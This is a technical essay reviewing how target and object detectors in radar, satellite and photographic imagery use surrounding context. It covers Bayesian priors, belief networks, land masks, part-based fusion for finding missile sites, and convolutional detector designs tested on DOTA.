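A detector can use context before it examines the candidate. In the example, it could identify the revetment first, raise the starting probability (called the prior) from 0.1% to 3.8%, and then apply the appearance ratio of 50. It would reach the same 66.7%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

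Blacknell (2001), in *Contextual information in SAR target detection*, applied this principle to a radar detector by varying the prior probability of a target at each pixel according to its surroundings. Ordinary detectors compare how likely a pixel's brightness is to come from a target or from clutter, using a prior that ignores the surroundings. Military vehicles tend to park in fields close to hedges and the edges of woods, where they have cover, and they often travel in groups, so Blacknell's prior depended on those features and on other vehicles nearby.

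In effect, this changes the threshold from place to place. Suppose a detector reports a pixel only when a target is more likely than clutter. Where the prior is one in 1,000, the brightness must have a likelihood ratio above 999. If the prior beside a hedge were one in 100, a ratio above 99 would be enough. The detector would then be more likely to find a faint vehicle there, but also more likely to report a bright gatepost as a target. SAIP's first stage, by contrast, applied one threshold everywhere.

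Blacknell tried various combinations of contextual information on simulated radar images and found that using all of it improved performance by about 13%. That is a useful gain, but a simulation's designer must also decide where the vehicles park. If they park beside hedges at the rate built into the detector, the test measures how much correct context helps, but it can't establish how often a real army's vehicles park there or how much performance would drop against crews that had learned to avoid hedges.

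Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2009) applied a similar approach to real radar images. Their program first classified the terrain and located its boundaries, then adjusted the probability of a target according to terrain type, distance to a hedge and the presence of other targets. It found more of the vehicles than a standard detector did and raised noticeably fewer false alarms. This is better evidence that such cues can help than a simulation provides. However, the program took its context from the same image as the target, so if it mistakes a patch of rough grass for the edge of a wood, it wrongly raises the prior probability of a target there.

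Using neighboring vehicles raises a further problem, since the neighbors haven't yet been confirmed as vehicles. Ducksbury, Booth and Radford (1995), in *Vehicle detection in infrared linescan imagery using belief networks*, let neighboring detections strengthen one another. They combined a vehicle detector with separate detectors for tracks and shadows in infrared images taken looking down from an aircraft. A feedback loop made the vehicle detector more sensitive where the combined evidence suggested activity.

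Greater sensitivity near a likely target should help with a convoy in which one truck is clear and the next is faint. It could also make the system mistake a farmyard for a convoy. Two tractors that each look slightly like military vehicles would raise each other's scores, and the extra sensitivity might then lead the system to flag a nearby hay wagon too. A careful design lets a candidate's neighbors contribute only their own evidence. Otherwise, the first tractor raises the second's score, the second passes the increase back, and the first tractor's appearance is counted twice in its own score.

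### Networks that keep track of dependence

Ducksbury and colleagues use a Bayesian network, also called a belief network. This is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether a bank is present, and arrows connect nodes that directly depend on each other. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. When evidence arrives at one node, the program updates the probabilities at the others.

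An engineer would draw an arrow from "launcher" to "bank" and another from "bank" to "crescent," the bank's shadow. No arrow runs directly from "launcher" to "crescent," so the crescent is evidence for the launcher only through the bank. If the bank is already known to be there, finding the crescent doesn't change the probability of a launcher. If the bank is hard to see, finding the crescent makes both the bank and the launcher more likely, but the two detectors together can't add more evidence for the launcher than knowing for certain that the bank is there.

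The diagram also reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Six cues that are each either present or absent can occur in 64 combinations, so a table that allows for any dependence among them needs 63 probabilities for launchers and 63 for other objects. Assuming full independence reduces this to six for each. A network falls in between because it needs extra probabilities only where the designer has drawn an arrow. Leaving out an arrow between two cues assumes that neither depends directly on the other.

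Designers may also leave arrows out to save computing time. In *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006) were concerned that a full network might take too long during an actual engagement, so they investigated ways to combine the outputs of several small networks running in parallel. When the system combines those outputs, it must account for whatever connects two of the small networks, or it will count the same evidence twice.

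Researchers have used Bayesian networks to model quite different kinds of context. *Bayesian inference-based fusion of radar imagery, military forces and tactical terrain models* (Levitt, Winter and colleagues, 1995) describes a system that took in radar images and ranked interpretations of which military units were present, where they were and how they were arranged. It used models of terrain and of the formations that units were expected to adopt. In such a system, a vehicle is evidence that its battalion is present, which is in turn evidence about other vehicles. *Bayesian Networks for Incorporation of Contextual Information in Target Recognition Systems* (Copsey and Webb, 2002) proposes networks as a general way to bring context into recognition.

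The "contextual features" in *Contextual Features and Bayesian Belief Networks for Improved Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Situ, Friend and colleagues, 2016) describe the shape of the target itself, so they aren't context under the definition used here. The problem was that a vehicle's radar return changes with the angle of view. The team separated each target from the rest of its image, extracted shape features, and combined them with range profiles, which record the echo's strength at each distance from the radar. They trained three kinds of classifier (template matching, a neural network and a Bayesian network) on data from many angles, then tested them on steeper downward views absent from the training data.

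The improvement in accuracy over earlier methods was statistically significant. Situ's master's thesis, *Combat Identification of Synthetic Aperture Radar Images using Contextual Features* (2012), which preceded the article, also reported gains from adding the shape features, both in a Bayesian network and directly in template matching. These gains are evidence that a second description of the object helps when the viewing angle changes. Neither work supports the claim that hedges or revetments improve recognition, although the titles could give that impression.

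Their features do illustrate the independence problem well. Turning a truck relative to the radar changes both its outline and its range profile, so the two vary together even among trucks of one type. A network can account for this by including the viewing angle as a node that points to both.

### Where the probabilities come from

A bad input makes any of these calculations unreliable. Situ and colleagues could learn their probabilities from labeled radar images. Levitt and colleagues relied on models of how forces deploy. Those models are only as good as the intelligence behind them, and new orders can make them obsolete. Blacknell started from general military knowledge that vehicles tend to use cover. This knowledge gives the direction of the adjustment, but someone still has to choose its size.

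People easily choose such numbers but have trouble seeing what they imply. In *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, George, Banerjee and Moore (2018) consider a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, either over Kyiv or over New York. They suggest an operator might correct this to 90% for Kyiv and 0.01% for New York. Both corrections sound sensible, but the first multiplies the odds by 2.25 and the second divides them by about 40,000, so the difference in location changes the odds by a factor of about 90,000. Few operators would have a basis for choosing that factor over 9,000 or 900,000.

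George and colleagues wanted to replace such corrections with a calculation. Their model starts from how often each type of object appears in a given context and which types appear together. It treats a scene as a random draw from those patterns and each sensor reading as a blurred version of an object in the scene. The program then infers the objects from the readings. The lower the sensor's stated uncertainty, the less context can change the answer, so a confident reading stays almost as it was. This is sensible if the confidence is justified, but if the recognizer is overconfident, context would have almost no effect.

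The researchers' test case is an invented missile attack. One warhead is clearly an ACME. Another could equally well be an ACME, a GLOBEX or a TRIOZAP based on the sensor data alone, so without context the probability that it is a TRIOZAP is 0.334. That probability falls to 0.155 if the attack comes from the kingdom of Iowa, which seldom uses TRIOZAPs, and rises to 0.667 if it comes from Ohio, which uses them often. The sensor data are the same in each case, so the differences come entirely from frequencies and correlations that the researchers made up.

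One of those inputs doesn't fit the story. Ohio supposedly launches ACME and TRIOZAP warheads together, but the printed correlation between them is negative (−0.65), which may be a misprint. A reader who saw only the result, 0.667, would find it reasonable and have no reason to check. The result also depended on the method of calculation, since four ways of approximating the answer for Ohio from the same inputs gave values from 0.667 to 0.747.

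The team also took frequencies from COCO, a collection of more than 82,000 labeled everyday photographs. This time, the sensor data left it unclear whether a blurred object beside a dog was another dog, a cat or a pair of skis. The model gave skis a probability of 21.8% using the whole collection, 0.65% using the patterns for animal pictures and 63.67% using those for sports pictures. Using counts is a real improvement on guessing, but these counts reflect what people photographed, and the answer still depended heavily on which set of photographs someone considered relevant.

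If nobody knows which set applies, George and colleagues average over the possibilities, giving more weight to contexts that fit the scene. An analyst can do the same with the revetment. Suppose the analyst thinks the system is equally likely to be in the original region, where the ratio is 40, or in farm country, where it is 4. Objects with this appearance in a bank are four times as common in farm country, so finding one makes farm country 80% likely. The probability of a launcher is 66.7% in the original region and 16.7% in farm country, so the weighted average is 26.7%, compared with about 42% if the two regions were weighted equally.

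## Detecting roads, water and companion equipment as separate evidence

A system must locate a road or lake before using it as evidence. It can take the location from a map, have a person mark it, or run a separate detector, and then combine the result with the object's score. An analyst who gets a report of a vehicle can then check whether the road is there and how much it added to the score.

### Distance functions for roads and lakes

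*Method to aid object detection in images by incorporating contextual information*, a US patent by Ebersole and Ebersole first filed in 1999, describes a tool for marking features such as roads and lakes on an image. Each marked feature has a "sphere of influence," a function that sets how much it changes the confidence in a target at each distance. A two-lane road strongly raises the confidence in a car within one lane width of its center line. The effect is weaker out to two lane widths, where cars may be parked on the shoulder, and disappears beyond that. The function slopes gradually between these levels, so a slightly misplaced center line makes little difference. A lake lowers the confidence in cars and tanks but raises it for boats.

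In the simplest version, the program starts at 50%, adds the value of every function at that point, and limits the result to between 0% and 100%. Suppose a road adds 30 points for a car and a lake subtracts 60. A possible car on the road gets 80%, one on a bridge over the lake gets 20%, and one on a ferry gets 0%. A user who has noticed the ferry can draw a region around it where vehicles are likely. The patent also allows one feature to cancel another. In its example, a minefield can remove a road's positive effect entirely. A ferry could cancel the lake's effect in the same way, but only if someone has marked the ferry.

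Adding points is easy to follow, but it departs from Bayes' rule. Thirty points raise one candidate from 50% to 80%, which multiplies its odds by 4, and another from 1% to 31%, which multiplies its odds by about 44. The same road has far more weight for an unlikely candidate than for a more likely one. Adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios would avoid this and still show a separate number for each cue.

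Ebersole and Ebersole also propose using context twice. The program would first make the detector more sensitive near roads, then raise the confidence of anything it detected there. They expect this to find more targets with fewer false alarms. But the same road would then count twice in favor of a faint object that was detected only because of the added sensitivity.

The display shows a symbol and a confidence figure for each candidate, the marked features, and colored shading where those features raise or lower confidence. In one example, adding a road cut the confidence for some candidates from 100% to 50%, and the user could see why. The results depend heavily on the user's knowledge. Another example assumes that targets stay away from tree lines, so a tree line lowers confidence, whereas Blacknell's radar detector raised the probability of a vehicle at the edge of a wood. The tool has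 a button for each assumption.

Marking features by hand takes time, so some systems label the surroundings automatically. *Enhancing long-range Automatic Target Recognition using spatial context*, by Rodger, Abbott and colleagues, describes a system that uses a thermal camera to find targets and a color image to sort the scene into sky, road, water, buildings and vegetation. The system reads the label at 20 points above, below and beside each candidate. It calculates how typical those labels are for each type of object, based on 20 photographs per type, and adjusts the recognition network's scores accordingly.

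Accuracy on distant targets rose from 39.5% to about 92%. Most of the gain came from relabeling the many land vehicles that the network had called "long-range target," a label the new step removed from the choices. The team didn't test removing the label without adding context, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from context. The step also couldn't reject detections. If the network had labeled a rock as a vehicle, the step could change the label to "helicopter" but couldn't mark the detection as a false alarm.

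### Land masks and ships in port

A land mask marks which pixels are land so that a ship detector can ignore them. It discards all the strong radar echoes from cranes, buildings and trucks on shore. Land masking is the first step of ship detection in the European Space Agency's training exercise *OCEA01 ShipDetection Trieste* (2021).

A land mask can remove most of the bright pixels in a port. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) measures trade from changes in bright radar echoes. In 44 samples, each covering one port for one month, a median of 86.6% of the brightest pixels were on land. But "land" there includes the quay and everything berthed against it, so a detector that used the same boundary would lose loading ships as well as cranes.

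A ship in dry dock is inside the coastline, so an ordinary land mask removes it. In Bayes' rule, the mask amounts to a likelihood ratio of zero for anything on land, so the ship is rejected however much it looks like one. A large but limited penalty based on distance from the water would still allow a very clear ship to be detected. Designers can also cut holes in the mask for known docks and berths, although this wouldn't have helped with the slips that North Vietnamese crews dredged into river banks.

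A more precise map helps near the shore but can introduce another error. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues, 2025) describes mapping a dock so that an autonomous ferry can track kayaks and other small boats nearby, where an imprecise mask can hide them. The researchers scanned the dock with a laser, but a scan also records any boat moored there, and the map would then treat that boat as part of the dock. To prevent this, they used a neural network to find boats in camera images and removed them from the scan. The more accurate map improved tracking close to shore.

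Another option is to highlight likely places instead of deleting unlikely ones. *Context-Driven Ship, Vehicle, and Aircraft Detection in Colored Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2026) shades radar images to bring out areas where ships may berth or vehicles may park, and reports better results than many existing detectors. An analyst can see the highlighted areas, but the shading also changes the detector's input, so measuring how much it added to a score would require running the detector again without the shading.

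Many ships also broadcast their position by radio, which provides evidence from outside the image. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) compares each ship detected by radar with nearby broadcasts. Its matching score subtracts separate penalties for differences in position, heading and length, so a reviewer can see which difference prevented a match. *DarkVesselNet* also uses separate labels for a bright radar object, a probable vessel, a vessel with no matching broadcast, and an alert for review. Vessels close to shore remain a common source of false positives.

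### Searching southeastern China for missile sites

The most detailed public test of separate part detectors began with networks trained on satellite images of whole sites, without part detectors. Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri described these networks in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017). They searched about 90,000 square kilometers along the coast, an area with 16 sites, of which 14 were in a public list and two were found by people during the study.

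They trained the network for this search on 94 Chinese sites outside the study area. For each site, they also used images of places 5 kilometers to its north, south, east and west, which taught the network what similar land looked like without missiles. Rotating, flipping and shifting the 94 images produced nearly 900,000 training examples.

The network then examined 19.7 million overlapping squares, each 256 meters wide. It flagged about 9,300 of them, which the software grouped into 2,079 candidates. Four people with no experience of satellite imagery checked the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. Three people with more experience had needed about 60 hours to search the area by eye. The two groups did almost equally well, with average recall of 86% and 85% and precision of 95% for both.

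The training set was biased toward compact sites with recognizable layouts. Reviewers accepted a site only if they could recognize a pattern of launch areas and related features, and the team dropped 361 sites worldwide because their launch pads didn't fit into the 256-meter square. The 16 test sites were also ones that people had recognized. A battery dispersed among trees might not have entered either set, so the recall figures apply only to recognizable sites.

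Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, continued the work in the same area. A newer whole-site network reduced the candidates to 354, including all 16 real sites. To reduce the 338 false alarms, the researchers trained separate networks to detect launch pads, missiles, launchers and groups of launchers, and ran them on sharper images around each candidate.

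### Clustering, normalizing and combining the detections

Because the squares overlap, a real site usually triggers several of them, and clustering merges these into one candidate. The program first discards squares that score below a threshold. It then gives each remaining square a strength, which is a weighted sum of the scores around it:

strength = sum of (score × e^(−*d*/*R*))

Here *d* is the distance to a neighboring detection and *R* is the radius beyond which neighbors don't count. A neighbor at half the radius has a weight of 0.61, and one at the edge has a weight of 0.37. The program then keeps moving each point toward the weighted center of its neighbors until the points settle. Points that end up together form a cluster, and the sum of their strengths is the cluster's score. Cannaday and colleagues used a radius of 300 meters for sites and 32 meters for parts, about half the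 usual distance between launch pads.

Clustering treats agreement between neighboring squares as evidence, which can be a mistake. Marcum and colleagues discarded any cluster with only one detection. This removed a real site that the network had detected with 99.999% confidence in one square but in none of the adjacent ones, so the six people who checked the candidates never saw it.

Scores from different detectors also need a common scale. If a designer halves the spacing *s* between squares, four times as many fit within the radius. Each one also has four times as many neighbors, so the same object's cluster score becomes about 16 times as high. Cannaday and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each score by its approximate maximum:

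π² × (*R*/*s*)⁴ × (2 − 4/e)

The divisor is the number of squares within the radius, π(*R*/*s*)², multiplied by the greatest strength one square can have, π(*R*/*s*)²(2 − 4/e). It is about 83 if the radius is twice the spacing and about 1,335 if the radius is four times the spacing.

Normalization can't change the order of whole-site candidates, since it divides all their scores by the same number, but it matters when the program adds pad scores to launcher scores. With the whole-site score alone, the 16 real sites had an average rank of 62.8 in the list of candidates, compared with 8.5 for a perfect list. Adding the scores of four part detectors improved the average to 25.3 without normalization and 17.9 with it.

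In the last step, fusion, the program chose which candidates to keep. For each part, it counted the detections or clusters within 150 meters of the candidate's center. The simplest fusion rule kept a candidate if any part reached its threshold (three clusters for launchers). The team set these thresholds on sites outside the study area. They also trained small neural networks to combine the counts. The simple rule lets an analyst see which part caused a report, but with a neural network the analyst can see only the counts, not how much each one mattered.

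| What decides | Real sites kept, of 16 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site network alone | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| At least one launch pad | 13 | 9 | 59% |
| Neural network using detection counts | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| Neural network using cluster counts | 16 | 39 | 29% |

The last row shows the main result, in which errors fell by 88% and recall stayed at 100%. The launch pads account for much of the improvement, since detecting them alone eliminated all but nine false alarms, though it also missed three real sites.

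The team tried more than 200 combinations of parts, counts and fusion methods on the same 16 sites, so the best figure is probably somewhat optimistic. But the five best methods that kept every site all cut errors by at least 85%, so the large reduction isn't a single lucky result. The 100% recall is less certain. A method that finds only 83% of such sites in the long run would still find all of a random 16 about one time in 20, and trying many methods makes a perfect score by chance more likely.

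### What the missile detector had learned

The part detectors weren't completely separate. Missiles and launchers usually stand on launch pads, and the first set of negative examples, the training images without missiles or launchers, came from outside the sites. A missile detector could succeed partly by recognizing the pad. To prevent this, Cannaday and colleagues trained a second set of detectors with empty pads among the negative examples.

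Retraining hardly affected the results with the launcher detector. When its score was added to the whole-site score, the average rank of the real sites went from 28.1 to 28.8. With the missile detector, the average rank worsened from 43.6 to 79.1, which was worse than the whole-site network achieved alone. Cannaday and colleagues suggest that the retraining in effect taught the detectors to ignore the background. The missile detector's new negative examples also included launchers, so some of its earlier score may have come from mistaking launchers for missiles.

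Either way, its label was misleading, and a program that added its score to the pad detector's could count the same concrete twice. A fusion network can learn to discount such overlap if the overlap appears in its training examples.

### When launchers leave the site

As with a revetment, whether a launcher counts as context depends on the task. Launchers and pads are both parts of a missile site, so neither is context when the task is to recognize the site, but the pads are context when the task is to decide whether a certain truck is a launcher. A nearby village road is context for both tasks.

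Some parts of a site are also more permanent than others. Pads are fixed, but Marcum and colleagues explain that crews routinely move launchers between sites, take them on exercises or store them in nearby buildings, so a site without visible launchers may still be in use. The training images included both active and inactive sites, so a detection by the whole-site network is evidence only of a prepared place, as a star-shaped layout was in North Vietnam. SatNews' *Tehran Reconstitutes Air Defense Perimeter Amid Regional Buildup* (2026) reports launchers for the S-300, a long-range Russian air defense missile, returning to prepared revetments near Tehran after strikes in 2024.

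If the Chinese launchers left their sites and parked in the woods, the system would probably keep reporting the sites, because the pads would remain, but it would miss the launchers. The launcher detector runs only around candidates from the whole-site network, and a truck under trees doesn't look like a site. Even a truck near a candidate would fall short of the three launcher clusters that the simple rule requires.

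Running the launcher detector everywhere would instead produce too many errors to manage. Cannaday and colleagues estimate that a detector with 99% accuracy, examining squares 64 meters wide, would make about 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometers. At that rate, it would make roughly 800,000 in an area the size of the one they searched. Looking only at sites makes the search manageable, but it also prevents the software from finding launchers anywhere else.

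### Newer systems that look for parts

The University of Missouri thesis *Information fusion for robust detection of scarce features/objects* extends the method to construction sites. In *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to find French biogas plants, which turn manure and crop waste into methane. They looked for tanks and piles of feedstock inside each candidate.

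Their program calculates a probability for every possible number of tanks instead of counting those above a threshold. If it detects two possible tanks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the chance is 54% that both are real, 42% that only one is, and 4% that neither is. It does the same for the piles, weights each combination by how well it fits a biogas plant, and multiplies the result by the plant detector's confidence. On a validation set with 40 plants, the share the system found before its first false alarm rose from 62.5% to 95%.

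The weights came from the number of tanks and piles at known plants. They don't account for how often oil depots and farms have the same numbers, and that frequency can vary by region. The system found 84% of the known plants in Grand Est, the region its training images came from, but only 54% in Bretagne. The difference could come from the plants' layout or their appearance, and the overall figures don't separate the two.

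Other systems use general-purpose detectors and put the site-specific knowledge into explicit rules or descriptions. *Neurosymbolic Inference On Foundation Models For Remote Sensing Text-to-image Retrieval* (2025) finds objects and the directions they face, then searches for images in which they have the requested spatial relationship. In *Aperture*, Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026) ask a multimodal (image-and-text) model whether each part of a facility, such as the chimney of a coal power plant, is visible. They then average the probabilities the model assigns to "yes." For small parts, the model repeatedly picks the most promising quarter of the image until the part would be large enough to see.

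In a test on 800 industrial sites in the United States, India and China, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.2%, compared with 70.4% when the same model was given only the names of the facilities. With close-ups alone, the model scored 55.1%, so it still relied heavily on the view of the whole site.

Written descriptions are easy to update. After 100 brick kilns had switched to a cleaner design, Mondal and colleagues added the new design's features to the description, and the average score for recognizing the change rose from 0.34 to 0.73 without retraining. A complete test would also include kilns that hadn't switched, because a looser description could raise every kiln's score.

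The team also digitally erased three parts from each of 90 images to test whether the scores depended on the named parts. The score for the correct type of facility fell by an average of 0.43, but by only 0.06 for iron and steel plants. A user who read the list of parts would therefore have learned little about why the model recognized a steel plant.

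## Detection networks that learn context by themselves

Most modern detectors have no separate component for roads, water or launchers. Engineers train one network on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labeled its type. Training adjusts the network until its boxes and labels closely match the human ones. The network processes the pixels outside each box as well as those inside it. If the outside pixels help predict the label, training reinforces their use, even though nobody has specified them as cues.

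### How surroundings enter a detection

Many of these detectors are convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds the results to get one value in a new map. The next layer does the same to that map. If every kernel is 3 cells wide, a value in the first map depends on an area of the image 3 pixels wide, and a value in the second depends on an area 5 pixels wide. The area of the image that can affect a value is called its receptive field.

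Designers can widen the receptive field by adding layers, enlarging the kernels, or spacing out the cells that a kernel reads, which they call dilation. For a kernel *k* cells wide that reads every *d*th cell:

new width = old width + *d* × (*k* − 1)

Networks also shrink their feature maps with depth, so one cell in a late layer can represent a block 32 pixels wide. A kernel 11 cells wide then spans 352 pixels. At half a meter per pixel, that is 176 meters, enough to cover a launcher, the bank around it and part of the road leading in.

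The receptive field limits what can affect a detection, but what does affect it depends on training. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) examined this in driving scenes. They argue that a network learns roads sooner than cars because roads look simple and fill far more of the picture, and that deeper layers then blend the two. When they suppressed the road in an early layer of one detector, its performance fell more than when they suppressed the sky, and the drop was generally larger for small vehicles. In one simulated picture, a detector found three of four vehicles, but only one after they masked the road.

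A single picture is weak evidence, and a blanked-out road is itself an unusual input. The dependence also varied with the data. On another set of simulated scenes, removing any one type of background changed no more than about 3% of car detections.

### LSKNet's case for wide context

In *Large Selective Kernel Network for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2023), Li, Hou and colleagues argued that detectors misread small objects in overhead images because they use too little of the surroundings. Their example is a ship that looks much like a vehicle until the water around it is in view. A bridge looks like ordinary road without the water on either side. But a soccer field needs little context because its lines are distinctive. Li and colleagues therefore wanted the receptive field to vary across an image.

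Their network, LSKNet, repeats the following steps in each of its blocks:

1. A kernel 5 cells wide filters the input and produces a narrow-context map.
2. A second kernel, 7 cells wide and reading every third cell, filters that map. By the formula above, each value now depends on an area 5 + 3 × 6 = 23 cells wide.
3. At each location, the network takes the average and the maximum of the values in both maps. A further convolution turns these into two weights between 0 and 1, one for the narrow map and one for the wide map.
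4. The network multiplies each map by its weights and adds them together. After one more convolution, it uses the result to strengthen or weaken the original input at each location.

A single kernel 23 cells wide would cover the same area but need more than three times as many parameters. Although the network is called "selective," it can give both maps a high weight, or neither. It learns to set these weights from the same training on boxes and labels as everything else, so no one specifies that bridges need more context than soccer fields.

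The team tested LSKNet on DOTA, a public collection of 2,806 overhead images with 188,282 labeled objects in 15 categories, including planes, ships, bridges and vehicles. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall for each category, then averaged across the categories.

Wide context brought LSKNet only a small measured gain. Without selection, widening the receptive field from 11 cells to 23 raised mAP from 80.80% to 80.94%, and widening it further to 39 gave 80.84%. Adding selection at 23 cells gave 81.31%. ResNet-18, a standard network, scored 79.27% in the same detector, so the narrowest version of LSKNet without selection already had about three quarters of the full advantage over it.

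Li and colleagues also compared the area the weighted kernels covered with the size of each object's box. The ratio was highest for bridges and low for soccer fields, as they had predicted. This is good evidence that the network gave distant surroundings more weight around bridges. It doesn't establish that the network used the water, since other things usually found near bridges could have had the same effect.

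### When surroundings become noise

In *Poly Kernel Inception Network for Remote Sensing Detection*, Cai, Lai and colleagues (2024) objected that dilated kernels can skip over fine detail and that large kernels bring in background noise, which can hurt the detection of small objects. A small car may cover a few cells of a large kernel that also takes in roofs, trees and other cars. PKINet, their network, instead runs undilated kernels from 3 to 11 cells wide in parallel and combines the results.

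In their tests on DOTA, this mixture scored 78.16%. Large kernels alone did worse, scoring 77.67% at 11 cells wide and 77.32% at 15, but still beat kernels 3 cells wide alone, which scored 76.94%. PKINet also has a separate module for distant context, which added about one point. Cai and colleagues objected to designs that make small objects compete with too much context, not to using context at all.

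Scores by category support the warning only under some conditions. The table combines figures from Li and colleagues and from *Strip R-CNN* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) for three networks in the same type of detector. "Several sizes" means the researchers trained and tested on enlarged and reduced copies of the images as well as the originals.

| Category and images | ResNet-50 (standard) | LSKNet | PKINet |
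|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicles, one size | 78.93% | 74.95% | 80.25% |
| Small vehicles, several sizes | 79.71% | 82.20% | 80.41% |
| Bridges, one size | 54.78% | 57.72% | 55.81% |
| Bridges, several sizes | 61.09% | 63.13% | 58.95% |

With images at one size, LSKNet did better than the standard network on bridges and worse on small vehicles, as the noise argument predicts. With images at several sizes, it had the best score on both. Enlarging an image gives a small vehicle more pixels, which may be why the disadvantage disappeared. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since PKINet's team trained for 30 passes through the data at one size and LSKNet's team trained for 12. Still, whether wide context hurts small objects seems to depend partly on how small they are in the image.

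Background pixels, such as the roofs around a car, are called "context" if they help the detector on the test images and "noise" if they don't. Neither label describes how those pixels will affect a detector in another region.

### Strip R-CNN and later networks

When a square kernel is applied to a long, thin object such as a bridge or ship, much of the kernel covers background. Yuan and colleagues therefore replaced the large square kernel with two strips, one 19 cells wide and the other 19 cells tall, applied after a square kernel 5 cells wide. The strips scored only slightly higher than a 19 by 19 square kernel, 81.75% against 81.44%. They use fewer weights but still take in the surroundings, because the second strip is applied to the output of the first and together they cover a full square. With the initial kernel, the receptive field is 5 + 18 = 23 cells wide, the same as in LSKNet.

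Strip R-CNN scored 80.06% on DOTA with images at one size and 82.28% with images at several sizes. Yuan and colleagues got the 82.75% they present as a record by combining Strip R-CNN's output with another detector's.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PKINet-v2*, combined strips with small, large and dilated square kernels. After training, they merge these kernels into a single one that gives the same output much faster. They also compared recent networks in the same detector on one type of processor:

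| Network | Year | mAP on DOTA | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSKNet | 2023 | 77.49% | 51.0 |
| PKINet | 2024 | 78.39% | 14.1 |
| Strip R-CNN's network | 2025 | 79.85% | 46.4 |
| PKINet-v2 | 2026 | 80.46% | 54.6 |

Scores from separate papers are harder to compare, because the test procedure can affect the score more than the choice of network. Yuan and colleagues list LSKNet at 77.49% with images at one size and 81.64% with images at several sizes. That difference is larger than the difference between any two networks in the table.

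Designers also still disagree about kernel size. *MKSNet* (Zhang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) recommends large kernels specifically for small objects, which is nearly the opposite of PKINet's position, and uses learned weights, much like LSKNet's, to reduce the background noise.

### Why a higher score doesn't settle the question

All these figures come from test images collected in the same way as the training images. If ships in DOTA's training images are nearly always in water, so are the ships in its test images, and a detector that relies heavily on water loses almost no accuracy. Its score would be just as high whether it used water sensibly or could no longer recognize a ship without it.

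Suppose that 98% of the aircraft in an image collection stand on concrete aprons, and that detector A finds 90% of aircraft wherever they are. Detector B relies more on the concrete, so it finds 95% of aircraft on aprons but only 40% elsewhere. On test images from this collection, B finds 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9% of the aircraft, almost four percentage points more than A. If the air force later keeps half its aircraft on roads and half on aprons, B finds only 67.5%, while A still finds 90%.

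B is the better detector as long as fewer than about one aircraft in eleven is off the apron, which could make it a reasonable choice in peacetime. But the overall score doesn't show how well B would work if more aircraft later moved off the aprons. Even a test set of 1,000 aircraft would include only 20 away from the aprons, and the results for those 20 would barely affect the average.

Testing on more collections doesn't solve this problem if the researchers retrain the network each time. On DIOR-R, another set of overhead images, LSKNet scored 65.90%, PKINet 67.03% and Strip R-CNN 68.70%. They ranked in the same order on DOTA, which suggests that the designs are useful in general. But each network learned from DIOR-R's own training images, and so from the usual surroundings of the objects in that collection.

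### Measuring what is usual

To test detectors in unusual surroundings, researchers need a measure of "unusual." Two recent studies use normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two things appear in the same image with how often they would by chance:

NPMI = log[*P*(both) / (*P*(first) × *P*(second))] / −log *P*(both)

It runs from −1 for things that never appear together, through 0 for things that appear together as often as chance predicts, to 1 for things that always appear together.

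In a hypothetical set of 1,000 overhead images, 100 contain aircraft, 100 contain an apron and 80 contain both. Only 10 would contain both by chance, so they appear together eight times as often as expected. The NPMI is log 8 / −log 0.08, or 0.82. If 500 images contain farmland and 5 of those also contain aircraft, compared with 50 expected by chance, the NPMI is −0.43. Dividing by −log *P*(both) keeps the scores for common and rare objects on the same scale.

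An NPMI value describes only the collection used to calculate it. It ignores where objects are in the picture, so an aircraft parked on an apron and one flying over it would count the same. It also differs from the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule, which is 36 in the example because aprons appear in 80% of images with aircraft and 2.2% of those without.

### Objects on new backgrounds

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, cut single objects out of 1,079 everyday photographs from the COCO collection and placed each one on 30 new backgrounds, ranging from scenes where such an object is rare to scenes where it is common. They chose backgrounds without other detectable objects, softened the edges of the cutouts and adjusted their brightness. They then ran five detectors, including convolutional networks and newer transformers, which can compare distant parts of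 an image directly.

All five detectors missed many more objects, with increases ranging from 90% for Deformable DETR to 227% for Faster R-CNN. These percentages are relative to each detector's original number of misses, so a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a 227% increase. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%. They may have fallen partly because the team designed the test to exclude backgrounds containing objects that a detector might report.

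A second test used 4,952 photographs, many with several objects, and tracked one randomly chosen object in each. Misses of that object rose by 24% to 72%, so the largest figures apply to objects shown alone.

Lowering the detection threshold recovered only some of the lost objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues checked whether a detector had produced any box that roughly matched the object, even at 1% confidence. On the most unusual fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%. Where a box still existed, its confidence fell by only 3.3% on average. An analyst reviewing a detector's output can reject a false alarm but can't correct a missed object, because it never appears on the list.

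Pasted objects can look wrong for reasons unrelated to context. Varying the amount of blending didn't change the general pattern. However, when the researchers sorted backgrounds by an irrelevant measure, how similarly the descriptions were spelled, misses still rose by 40% to 126% on average. Some of the loss therefore came from moving the object to any new scene.

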